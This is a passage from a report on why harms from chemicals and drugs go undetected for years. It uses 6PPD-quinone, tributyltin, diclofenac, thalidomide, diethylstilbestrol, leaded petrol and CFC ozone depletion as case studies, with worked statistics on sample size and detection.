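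Rubber chemists had known for decades that a compound with this formula formed in reactions with ozone, but its published structure had been wrong for 40 years. A toxicologist who made the published molecule would have tested the wrong substance.

Tian and colleagues first put the concentration that kills half of young coho at 0.79 micrograms per litre. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* explains that they later lowered it to 0.095 micrograms (95 nanograms) per litre, using a commercial reference standard and better methods. The table combines the lower figure with results collected in *Where the rubber meets the road* and *Environmental Occurrence, Influencing Factors, and Toxic Effects of 6PPD-Q*. The tests lasted between one and four days, so small differences between results mean little.

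| Species | Concentration that kills half (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| Coho salmon, just starting to feed | 0.041 |
| Coho salmon, juvenile | 0.095 |
| Brook trout | 0.59 |
| Rainbow trout | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Chinook salmon, just starting to feed | More than 67 |
| Water flea (*Daphnia magna*) | More than 60 |
| Zebrafish | More than 70 in one study, 309 in another |

Zebrafish and water fleas, both standard laboratory animals, are at least 600 times less sensitive than juvenile coho. How closely a species is related to coho is also a poor guide to its sensitivity. Chinook and chum salmon are both close relatives of coho, but in *Treading Water* chum seemed unaffected by tyre-particle water that killed coho.

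Regulators have moved slowly since the discovery. In August 2023 three Native American tribes asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prohibit 6PPD in tyres, and the agency granted the petition that November. It is now gathering information on the risks, through its *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on 6PPD and Its Transformation Product, 6PPD-quinone*, before it drafts any rule. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the EPA has given companies another year, until 21 May 2027, to submit information on 6PPD and 6PPD-quinone under a separate reporting rule.

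Fishing groups have sued 13 tyre makers, and AFP's *Tire companies face US trial on additive said to kill salmon* (2026) reports that the trial opened in San Francisco in January. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Sumitomo Summary Judgment* identifies the main question as whether 6PPD in tyres made runoff toxic to protected fish and so caused a "take", the Endangered Species Act's term for killing or harming them. Neither the United States nor the European Union had banned 6PPD when Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci published their review in May 2026. The EPA is still collecting evidence, so a US ban does not look close.

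A substitute for 6PPD could repeat the problem, because several of its chemical relatives that protect rubber also turn into quinones. *Acute Toxicities of Three Para-Phenylenediamine Quinones to Coho Salmon* cites tests on trout cells which suggest that one of these quinones, 7PPD-quinone, is about as toxic to salmon and trout as 6PPD-quinone.

### A ship paint that sterilised snails

The search for the tyre poison depended on a fish that dies within hours of exposure. ITRC points out that this method may not work for most pollutants, because they cause slower, non-lethal harm. Tributyltin harmed sea snails in this way.

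About a decade after boat owners began to use tributyltin paint, Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci write, a chance discovery started the research that eventually linked the paint to imposex, the growth of male organs on female sea snails. Imposex left many of the females sterile. In some species it begins at one nanogram of tributyltin per litre, which is one gram in 400 Olympic swimming pools. Adults survive at such levels, so there are no mass deaths to notice. The population shrinks because too few young replace the old, and in some places the snails disappeared.

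Tributyltin also harmed oysters. At two nanograms per litre, it made their shells grow thick and deformed, which made them hard to sell and led France to restrict its use in 1982. From the 1980s, surveys found imposex in many countries, even far from harbours and shipping lanes. Biologists have recorded harm from tributyltin in more than 200 species of mollusc. International support for a ban grew only in the late 1990s, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, phased in a worldwide ban between 2003 and 2008.

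The biological mechanism took even longer to find. After many false leads, researchers found that tributyltin activates the retinoid X receptor, a protein that helps control genes. Very different kinds of animals have this receptor, which helps explain why tributyltin also harms crustaceans and fish.

### What the tests left out

Tributyltin paint and 6PPD both came into use in the 1960s, when hardly anyone required tests for such substances. The United States did not pass its main law on industrial chemicals until 1976. But ordinary toxicology tests would not have revealed the harm in any of the three cases.

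| Substance | Ordinary question | Question that would have exposed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | Is it safe for cattle and people? | What happens to a vulture that eats a treated cow? |
| 6PPD | Is 6PPD toxic? | Is the compound that it forms with ozone toxic? |
| Tributyltin | What concentration kills? | What concentration stops snails from breeding? |

Testing only the original substance is probably the widest of these gaps. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci expect the environment to contain many more breakdown and reaction products than original chemicals, and some of these products are more harmful. Certain detergents do not act like oestrogen but degrade into nonylphenol, which does. In tests by Tian and colleagues, 6PPD's quinone was about 300 times more toxic to coho than 6PPD itself, though the figure is rough because 6PPD is so unstable in water.

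Hardy test species only partly explain the tyre case. Zebrafish and water fleas tolerate the quinone, but rainbow trout, another common laboratory fish, die at one or two micrograms per litre, which would have worried any regulator.

Even tests on the hardy species might have been enough to reveal the hazard. Under European guidance, assessors who have only short-term tests generally divide the lowest lethal concentration by 1,000 to allow for more sensitive animals. For the water flea, that gives a supposedly safe level of about 0.06 micrograms per litre. Tian and colleagues reported 0.8 to 19 micrograms per litre in Seattle road runoff, which is above that level even if the later correction reduces the figures eightfold. An assessor could also have read "few deaths at the highest dose" as "no hazard". But nobody could make either judgement, because nobody had tested the quinone.

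The choice of test species matters more with diclofenac. *Effectiveness of Action in India to Reduce Exposure of Gyps Vultures* lists four species of *Gyps* vulture that died within days in dosing experiments. The North American turkey vulture seems fairly insensitive to the drug, so even a careful company that tested it on a vulture could have picked that species and found no harm.

DDT was breaking birds' eggs, which tests of how much it took to kill an adult did not detect. When the biologist Rachel Carson linked pesticides such as DDT to the disappearance of birds, Bowles recounts, scientists and industry objected that chemicals with such low acute toxicity could not be responsible. Regulators have since narrowed this gap by adding longer tests of growth and breeding.

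Unexpected routes are harder to deal with because the usual warning signs may be absent. Regulators pay special attention to chemicals that persist in the environment and accumulate in animals. Diclofenac, which killed millions of vultures, does neither to any great extent, so a screen for those properties would have given it a low priority.

### Whether wider testing would have helped

No one can test every chemical on every species. About 350,000 registered chemicals and roughly 5 to 11 million species make about two to four trillion pairs to test, not counting reaction products or mixtures. Fish alone account for about 13 billion of those pairs.

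By 1980, Richard Schoettger's US fisheries laboratory had carried out 1,587 short-term tests on 271 chemicals, using 58 species. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci doubt that any single laboratory could repeat this work today, yet it covered at most about a tenth of the possible pairings of chemical and species. Companies introduce more than 2,000 new chemicals a year. Even among medicines, which scientists study unusually well, only about 12 per cent have a full set of environmental data. The public and politicians are also pressing for fewer animal tests.

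A few well-chosen experiments would have been enough to reveal the danger, though, and diclofenac is the clearest example. Frank and Sudarshan think it plausible that India could have avoided the collapse of its vultures by testing new chemicals on at least its keystone species, those an ecosystem most depends on. Vultures were an obvious candidate, since farmers across the country relied on them. There were also warning signs. Oaks and colleagues note that related painkillers could damage the kidneys of chickens, cranes and quail. Feeding treated meat to a handful of vultures would very probably have exposed the problem. Researchers later used similar tests to identify meloxicam as a safer drug.

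Testing could probably have caught the tyre problem too. Rubber chemists were already exposing 6PPD to ozone, and someone only had to test the resulting chemicals on trout. Earlier work had also found used tyres more toxic to rainbow trout than new ones, which hinted that something formed as tyres aged. A test of worn rubber soaked in water, the state in which the product reaches the river, would not have required anyone to know that the quinone existed.

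The harm from tributyltin would have been the hardest to detect. A test would have had to use snails, run long enough to affect breeding and include a check of the females' sex organs. Testing the paint on other sea creatures was a natural idea, since it was meant to repel sea life, but nobody in the 1960s had much reason to design such a test.

All three verdicts benefit from hindsight. Someone assessing a new cattle drug today can ask about vultures because of diclofenac, but could also ask about dung beetles, soil fungi or the fish in the pond where the cattle drink. Most of these questions would lead to nothing, and no one can say beforehand which ones matter. Bowles argues that regulators tend to base their tests on the last disaster. They learned from DDT to look for chemicals that dissolve in fat, because those build up along food chains. Some PFAS also build up, but by binding to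 proteins, so how well they dissolve in fat is a poor guide to the danger.

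## Why a real effect stays invisible in the data

Once a product is on sale, the harm it causes appears in the same records as illness and misfortune that would have happened anyway. How soon anyone can tell the two apart depends largely on how rare the harm is without the product, how large the effect is, how long it takes to appear, and whether some people remain unexposed.

Leaded petrol was a difficult case on all four counts. Commercial interest explains much of the 56-year delay between its first sale and the finding that it harmed children. But small effects are also hard to detect, so for most of that time the companies could say that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

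### What a clean result can hide

Suppose doctors follow *n* people who take a new drug, and none of them develops a certain liver disease. If the drug causes the disease in a fraction *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n* (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3), so 3/*n* is about the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases. With 3,000 people, that rate is 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, it could cause 10,000 cases of liver disease even though the trial found none.

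The same harm is harder to detect when the disease also occurs without the drug. If 10 people in 1,000 get the disease anyway and the drug causes one more case per 1,000, researchers would need about 163,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Other harms leave no cases to count. A child who would have scored 100 on an intelligence test and scores 96 instead looks perfectly ordinary, and the loss appears only in the average of a large group. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

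*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the shift in the average, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent effect to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Intelligence tests have a standard deviation of 15, so detecting a loss of 4 points takes about 220 children per group, and detecting a loss of 1 point takes about 3,500.

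A shift of this size can still matter a great deal. According to the European Environment Agency, a 5-point fall in the average roughly doubles the number of severely disabled children and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones.

Researchers who find no significant difference often call their result "negative", and readers then take it as evidence of safety. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, Grandjean recommends asking how large an effect the study could have missed. Suppose a team tests 220 children per group and measures a gap of 1 point. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +4, so the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a loss of nearly 4 points.

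The usual remedy is a larger study, but that is not always possible with wildlife. Grandjean cites a review of marine mammal monitoring programmes which found that 72 to 90 per cent of precipitous declines in whales, depending on the species, would not have reached statistical significance. The same was true of 55 per cent of precipitous declines in polar bears.

### Thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol

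The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. When women took it early in pregnancy, many of their babies had missing or severely shortened arms and legs. This injury was so rare that many obstetricians had never seen a case, and it appeared within months of the mother taking the drug. In 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently identified the cause, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany that November.

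Thalidomide's detection lag was about four years, compared with ten for diclofenac, which had the shortest lag of the nine cases dated earlier in this report. Four years still seems long for birth defects this obvious. Sales took time to grow, each clinic saw only a few of the affected children, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects to combine the clinics' cases. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. If thalidomide had instead lowered each child's intelligence by 4 points, doctors would probably have kept prescribing it for many more years.

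Diethylstilbestrol also caused a very rare harm, but the harm took a generation to appear. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a type of vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. For each patient, they found four women born in the same hospital at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol while pregnant with them, and none of the 32 comparison mothers had.

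Eight patients were enough to detect the effect because almost nothing else causes this cancer in young women. In seven of the eight sets of five mothers, only the patient's mother had taken the drug. If the drug were irrelevant, the chance that the one exposed mother was the patient's would be one in five for each set, or one in 78,125 for all seven.

No study in 1955, however large, could have given the same answer. Later studies put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, but the cancer rarely appears before the mid-teens, so a study of a million exposed girls under ten would have found almost no cases. The *n* in the 3/*n* rule can therefore include only people whose exposure began long enough ago for the harm to have appeared.

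The drug also seems to have raised the mothers' own risk of breast cancer by about a third. Breast cancer is common, so this effect was much harder to see. Researchers did not establish it until the 1980s, when they compared several thousand women.

### The warnings about leaded petrol

In 1921, chemists at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault caused by fuel igniting too early. The company began selling the additive in petrol in 1923 as "Ethyl", leaving the word "lead" off the label. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, according to the European Environment Agency, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Thomas Midgley, the chemist who later also invented CFCs, replied that General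 Motors had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

The first victims were the workers who made the additive. In October 1924, men at a plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within days. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports 13 to 15 known deaths across three plants and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Nobody needed statistics to connect these cases with the factories, because the harm was violent and almost immediate, and people who worked elsewhere did not have it.

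The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 to decide whether leaded petrol endangered the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. Haven Emerson of Columbia University objected to counting only deaths, because survivors might have mental disabilities. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, replied that the public had already used the fuel for 27 months, long enough to reveal any poisonings. He inferred safety from the absence of cases, which assumed that any harm would appear within 27 months and that doctors would recognise it.

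Robert Kehoe, a young physician who advised the manufacturers, promised that they would stop selling the additive if anyone showed "an actual hazard". Until then, he said, they should not discard such a useful product because of opinions. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*, points out that this rule put the risk on the public. If the fuel was harmful, proving it would take a long time, especially while the industry controlled most of the research, and people would keep breathing the lead in the meantime.

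A committee of experts then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. By the 3/*n* rule, even if none of the 252 had been ill, the true rate of illness in such workers could still have been about 1 in 84. The committee warned that longer exposure might lead to chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and asked the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service instead left the research to industry, which paid for all of it for the next 40 years.

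### How pollution came to count as normal

Kehoe became the leading American authority on lead and ran a laboratory that the industry had built. In his early studies, he compared men who handled the additive with other workers in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. After critics objected that the other workers had breathed the same air, Kehoe tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But according to Needleman, the farmers' pots and plates contained lead. Both comparison groups had been exposed, but Kehoe treated their lead levels as a natural baseline.

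Kehoe also held that young children were not poisoned below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. The average American child in 1976 had 13.7. By this definition, lead poisoning was rare and came from factories and peeling paint, not traffic.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he found that outside lead was contaminating his samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air, then used the same methods on Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age. All of them indicated that natural lead levels were far lower than Kehoe had assumed. In 1965 Patterson argued that scientists should call the lead levels in modern Americans "typical" and keep "natural" for levels before human pollution.

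Nriagu and Needleman both report that Patterson put modern lead levels in the body at about 100 times natural levels, while the European Environment Agency puts them at 600 times. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre for lead in pre-industrial blood, which would put the average American child's level in 1976 more than 800 times higher. By any of these estimates, almost all the lead in Kehoe's baseline came from pollution.

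Patterson had not shown that this pollution made anyone ill, so 1965 counts only as a first signal, and a debatable one. At Senate hearings in 1966, he argued that harm should increase gradually with the dose, with no sharp line between healthy and poisoned people. Kehoe testified that there was no danger. When a senator asked Kehoe whether he was certain, he replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

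Patterson suffered professionally for his position. After he refused research money from the Ethyl Corporation, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him. When the National Research Council chose a panel to study airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson out and made Kehoe a consultant. The panel reported in 1972 that it had found no evidence of harm at low levels.

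Officials continued to confuse common levels with safe ones. In 1982, the British government set its "action level" for lead in blood at 25 micrograms per decilitre, after a survey showed that nearly everyone was below it. The current US reference value, 3.5, is also based on the population. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* explains that it marks the 2.5 per cent of young children with the most lead in their blood, but the US health agency says openly that a child below it may still be harmed.

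### Comparing the harmed with the harmed

Kehoe's mistake also made any real effect much harder to detect. Suppose lead from traffic lowers city children's IQ by 4 points, and researchers compare them with children elsewhere who have also absorbed some lead.

| Points already lost by the comparison group | Gap that remains to be seen (*d*) | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 220 |
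| 1 | 3 | 390 |
| 2 | 2 | 880 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 0 | No number is enough |

The city children are harmed equally in every row. When the comparison group has also lost 3 points, the gap between the groups is a quarter as large. A study then needs 16 times as many children to detect it, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

The real relationship makes the effect even harder to detect, because the first traces of lead appear to do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which children lost 7.4 IQ points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but only 2.5 more as it rose from 10 to 30. If researchers could compare children at 30 with children at zero, the gap would be 9.9 points, and 36 children per group would be enough. If the lowest blood lead they could find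 was 10, the gap would be only 2.5 points, and they would need about 565 per group.

By the 1970s, researchers could still compare American children heavily exposed to lead with less exposed ones, but they no longer had an unexposed group. Chen and colleagues report that in a national survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

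In 1980, such a comparison misled New Zealand's health minister, who told parliament that children beside an Auckland motorway had no more lead in their blood than children in three other places, so petrol was unlikely to be the problem. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, found that one of those places was a suburb of old houses with lead paint and another was near a lead battery factory. The third was a new estate on former farmland, where the original researchers had measured significantly lower levels, which the minister's advisers had missed.

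### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, the psychiatrist whose 1979 study counts as the attribution, needed a record of exposure in early childhood. Lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a blood test at age seven is a poor measure of exposure at two. Relying on blood tests would have put some children in the wrong group and shrunk the visible gap, much as a polluted comparison group does. Lead stays in teeth, so he measured it in milk teeth, which children lose anyway. In a first study, published in 1972, teeth from inner-city clinics in Philadelphia averaged 51 parts per million of lead, and those from suburban clinics averaged 11.

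More than 2,100 first- and second-grade pupils in two Massachusetts towns gave at least one tooth for the main study. According to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, the team compared only the 58 children whose teeth had at least 27 parts per million of lead with the 100 whose teeth had less than 5.1. Choosing these extremes made *d* as large as possible in a population where everyone had absorbed some lead.

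In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman and his colleagues studied children with no obvious symptoms of lead poisoning. They reported that those with high lead levels did significantly worse on tests of intelligence, language and attention, and that none of 39 other variables explained the difference. Teachers also rated these children worse on nine of eleven aspects of classroom behaviour.

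The European Environment Agency puts the difference in IQ at 5 points. With groups of 58 and 100 and the usual standard deviation of 15, a true difference of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Unless these children varied less than children in general, the team was somewhat lucky to detect it. An equally careful team with a slightly different sample of children could easily have published a "negative" result.

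The lead industry attacked the study. According to a profile in Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008), an industry research organisation asked for the data within months, and Needleman refused. The psychologist Claire Ernhart published a critique in 1981, but the EPA reviewed the dispute and confirmed the findings. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, who had both testified for the industry, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A committee at the University of Pittsburgh unanimously cleared him. Pitt Med, the university's medical magazine, reports that the committee considered his conclusions robust but told him to correct and clarify parts of his published methods and to share the full data.

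The serious scientific question was confounding. Poorer families tend to live with more lead, and their children may score lower for other reasons, so a badly controlled study can show an effect that lead did not cause. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes a 1994 review of 26 studies, which concluded that low-level lead might cause a small loss of IQ but that researchers still had to consider other explanations. Confounding would inflate the measured gap in scores between high-lead and low-lead children, while lead in the comparison group would shrink it, since even the Massachusetts children with the least lead in their teeth were contaminated. These errors would not necessarily cancel out, and nobody in 1979 could say which was larger.

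### What catalytic converters changed

American regulators began to remove lead from petrol before Needleman published his main study, at first to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and General Motors announced that year that its new models would have converters, which clean exhaust gases with platinum. Lead ruins the platinum. Wilson and Horrocks note that in 1972 the EPA ordered petrol stations to offer a lead-free pump, mainly to protect the converters.

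The EPA's medical officers wanted a separate health-based rule because they feared lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum. The agency issued the rule in December 1973. The manufacturers sued, arguing that nobody had been poisoned by lead in the air, and won at first. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that regulation under the Clean Air Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The lawyers in these cases apparently knew nothing of the public dispute of the 1920s, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

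The limit that ended most of the lead exposure followed in 1985, and refiners replaced lead partly with MTBE, which caused other problems. Catalytic converters were a large part of the change in Europe too. Germany wanted them because air pollution was damaging its forests, which made it an ally of British campaigners worried about lead's effect on children's brains.

The phase-out also produced much of the evidence that justified it, because it gave researchers the comparison they had lacked. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, which was strong evidence that traffic was a major source. As levels dropped further, researchers could study children with very little lead in their blood, and they found IQ losses below 10 micrograms per decilitre. The US level of concern had been 60 in the 1960s, and the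 health agency lowered it repeatedly, to 10 by the early 1990s and eventually to 3.5.

### Estimates of the damage

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. More than 170 million people, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children.

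The national survey began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier blood lead levels from petrol consumption. Petrol was the dominant source of lead from the 1940s to the late 1980s, but their total of 824 million also includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and other sources, so it is not the toll of leaded petrol alone.

The conversion from blood lead to IQ is probably the weakest step. It relies on a pooled analysis of seven studies. *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (Ernhart, 2006) criticised that analysis for controlling poorly for children's circumstances. Ernhart had led one of the seven studies, so her criticism deserves attention despite her work for the lead industry. Even if the true effect were half as large, the loss would still exceed 400 million IQ points.

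Some of the same researchers have since estimated lead's effects on mental health and personality. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024) reports their conclusion that lead shifted neuroticism and conscientiousness across the whole population. These estimates are less certain because such traits are harder to measure than IQ and depend on at least as many other causes.

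In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, almost a century after the first sales. Lead from batteries, coal, paint and contaminated soil still reaches children. Chen and colleagues estimate that childhood lead exposure now costs the world more than $3.4 trillion a year.

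## How prediction and routine measurement shortened the delay

Atmospheric scientists had ozone measurements from before the hole opened over Antarctica, and they already had a theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Researchers who studied leaded petrol, by contrast, had no unpolluted people left for comparison. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole. Of the six worldwide treaties on the harms dated earlier in this report, the next fastest was the one on PFOA, which came seven years after researchers attributed harm to the chemical.

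Ozone depletion is one of the slowest cases, however, when the lag is counted from the deployment of CFCs. It took 54 years to detect. For the first 43 of those years, no theory linked CFCs to ozone loss, and hardly anyone was measuring CFCs in the air.

### Where an inert gas ends up

In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air from a research ship sailing between Britain and Antarctica. He used the electron capture detector, which he had invented in the 1950s and which responds to minute traces of chlorine compounds. In 1973 Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever made was still in the atmosphere, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of cooling gases. They hoped to use the gases to trace air movements, and wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

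For the air people breathe, that was right. But a gas that nothing destroys near the ground has to go somewhere, and in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out where. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light is strong enough there to break them apart, and a cycle begins:

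1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom from the CFC: CCl₂F₂ → CClF₂ + Cl.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of step 3 unchanged and returns to step 2. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound, which is why a trace gas could damage the whole layer. Chemists had found a similar cycle with nitrogen oxides a few years earlier, during a dispute over supersonic airliners, so part of the theory already existed.

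The 1974 paper gave a more specific warning than the vague worries that surround many products. It named the substance, the place and each reaction in the sequence, so other laboratories could test its claims separately by measuring reaction rates and looking for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

### Acting on a forecast

After other studies supported the theory, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada also restricted them. Hocherman and colleagues call this kind of response to a forecast a "shift-left". The change was fairly easy because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays.

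The bans did not cover other uses, and companies went on putting CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam and using them as cleaning solvents. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, the Academy lowered its estimate in 1982 to 5 to 7 per cent if production stayed at 1977 levels, and public interest faded.

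Diplomats kept working from the theory alone. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on ozone research and future controls, in March 1985, before the paper on the ozone hole came out in May. Bowles therefore has the order wrong in writing that the discovery of the hole quickly led to the convention. The convention did not oblige anyone to cut CFCs, and governments probably would not have gone much further on a forecast of a few per cent ozone loss.

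### The record from Halley Bay

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. They were studying air circulation, not pollution. Their instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly and weakly. The results are given in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

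The average October ozone level at Halley Bay fell from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey checked the readings with a second instrument and published them in 1985. Because they had more than 25 years of data from the same place, they could show that the fall was far outside the normal range.

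A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented very low spring ozone readings from Syowa, another Antarctic station, at a conference in 1984. His talk was strictly the first signal, but it covered only one year of measurements, and few people noticed it.

The two most recent ozone holes show how misleading a short record can be, because on their own they would suggest that the ozone layer was collapsing. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades. The UN's weather agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), reports that at its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). With the longer record, NOAA's scientists could attribute the 2026 hole to an unusually strong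 polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. They estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were as abundant as they were at their peak in 2000.

### The satellite that supposedly missed the hole

Ozone measurements from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite survived, since *Persistent extreme ultraviolet irradiance in Antarctica despite the ozone recovery onset* draws on them going back to 1979. A popular story says that the satellite detected the ozone hole years earlier, but wrongly adds that its software rejected the low readings as errors and threw them away.

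According to Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the satellite's data, the software kept readings below 180 units but flagged them as suspect, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before. In 1984 the team noticed a surge of flags in the data for October 1983. They compared the flagged readings with those from the ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units but, as they learned later, was wrong. The team still came to trust the satellite data and submitted its findings to a conference for the summer of 1985, but Farman's paper appeared first.

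The true story is less dramatic, but it still involves a delay. The flag was based on a belief about how low ozone could go, so readings below that limit needed extra checking just when they mattered most. That check then failed because one instrument was faulty. NASA would probably have announced the hole within months if the British had not. Halley Bay's more lasting advantage was its record, which went back to the 1950s, whereas the satellite's began in late 1978, when ozone over Antarctica was already falling.

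Better instruments could have revealed the damage much earlier, though not in Antarctica. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, published in 2026, is a thought experiment in which today's satellites had always existed. Scientists could then have detected human-caused ozone loss by the late 1950s, some 20 years before the theory. They would have found it high above the tropics, where the loss was small but exceeded natural variation. The main cause at that stage was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that industry used widely decades before CFCs became common in refrigerators and spray cans.

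The huge Antarctic ozone loss emerged later, where ozone varies widely from year to year. Nobody in 1955 had such a satellite or any reason to point one at the tropical stratosphere.

### What the theory had missed

Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause of ozone loss but not where the loss would be greatest. Their cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful about 40 kilometres up and scarce lower down, so it predicted a slow loss of a few per cent at high altitude. The hole was roughly 15 to 20 kilometres up, where, as *Evaluation of Antarctic Ozone Profiles derived from OMPS-LP by using Balloon-borne Ozonesondes* describes, nearly all the ozone disappears in early spring.

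The missing piece was the surface of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter the polar vortex keeps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, which is normally too dry for them. Most chlorine there sits in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which barely react with each other as gases. On a cloud particle they react quickly:

1. The two compounds release chlorine gas, which collects through the dark winter: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.
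2. When the sun returns, light splits the gas into chlorine atoms: Cl₂ → 2 Cl.
3. Each atom destroys an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. Two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair: ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂ → 2 Cl + O₂.

Step 4 frees the chlorine without needing free oxygen atoms, so ozone destruction can continue at low altitude. The modellers had left out reactions on surfaces. Bowles writes that scientists generally underestimated how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere and build up at the poles, which helps explain the omission.

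Scientists had rival explanations for the ozone hole in 1985. Some thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others thought solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides. Measurements could test both theories, because rising air would also bring up other gases from the lower atmosphere, and the solar theory required high levels of nitrogen oxides in the hole. An expedition led by the American chemist Susan Solomon went to Antarctica in 1986 and found a lot of reactive chlorine and very little nitrogen dioxide. The science news site SciTechDaily credits that expedition with confirming the cause. Aircraft flights into the hole in August and September 1987 gave stronger evidence, because ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

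Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while those flights were still under way. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the talks had relied on the global models rather than on the hole, whose cause was still in dispute. The hole very likely had some influence on the politics. Still, the theory's forecasts were credible enough to support a treaty, and the negotiators did not have to wait for scientists to explain the Antarctic chemistry.

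### A banned gas comes back

The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11 for most uses worldwide from 2010. Countries had reported making almost none since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues announced that someone was making it again.

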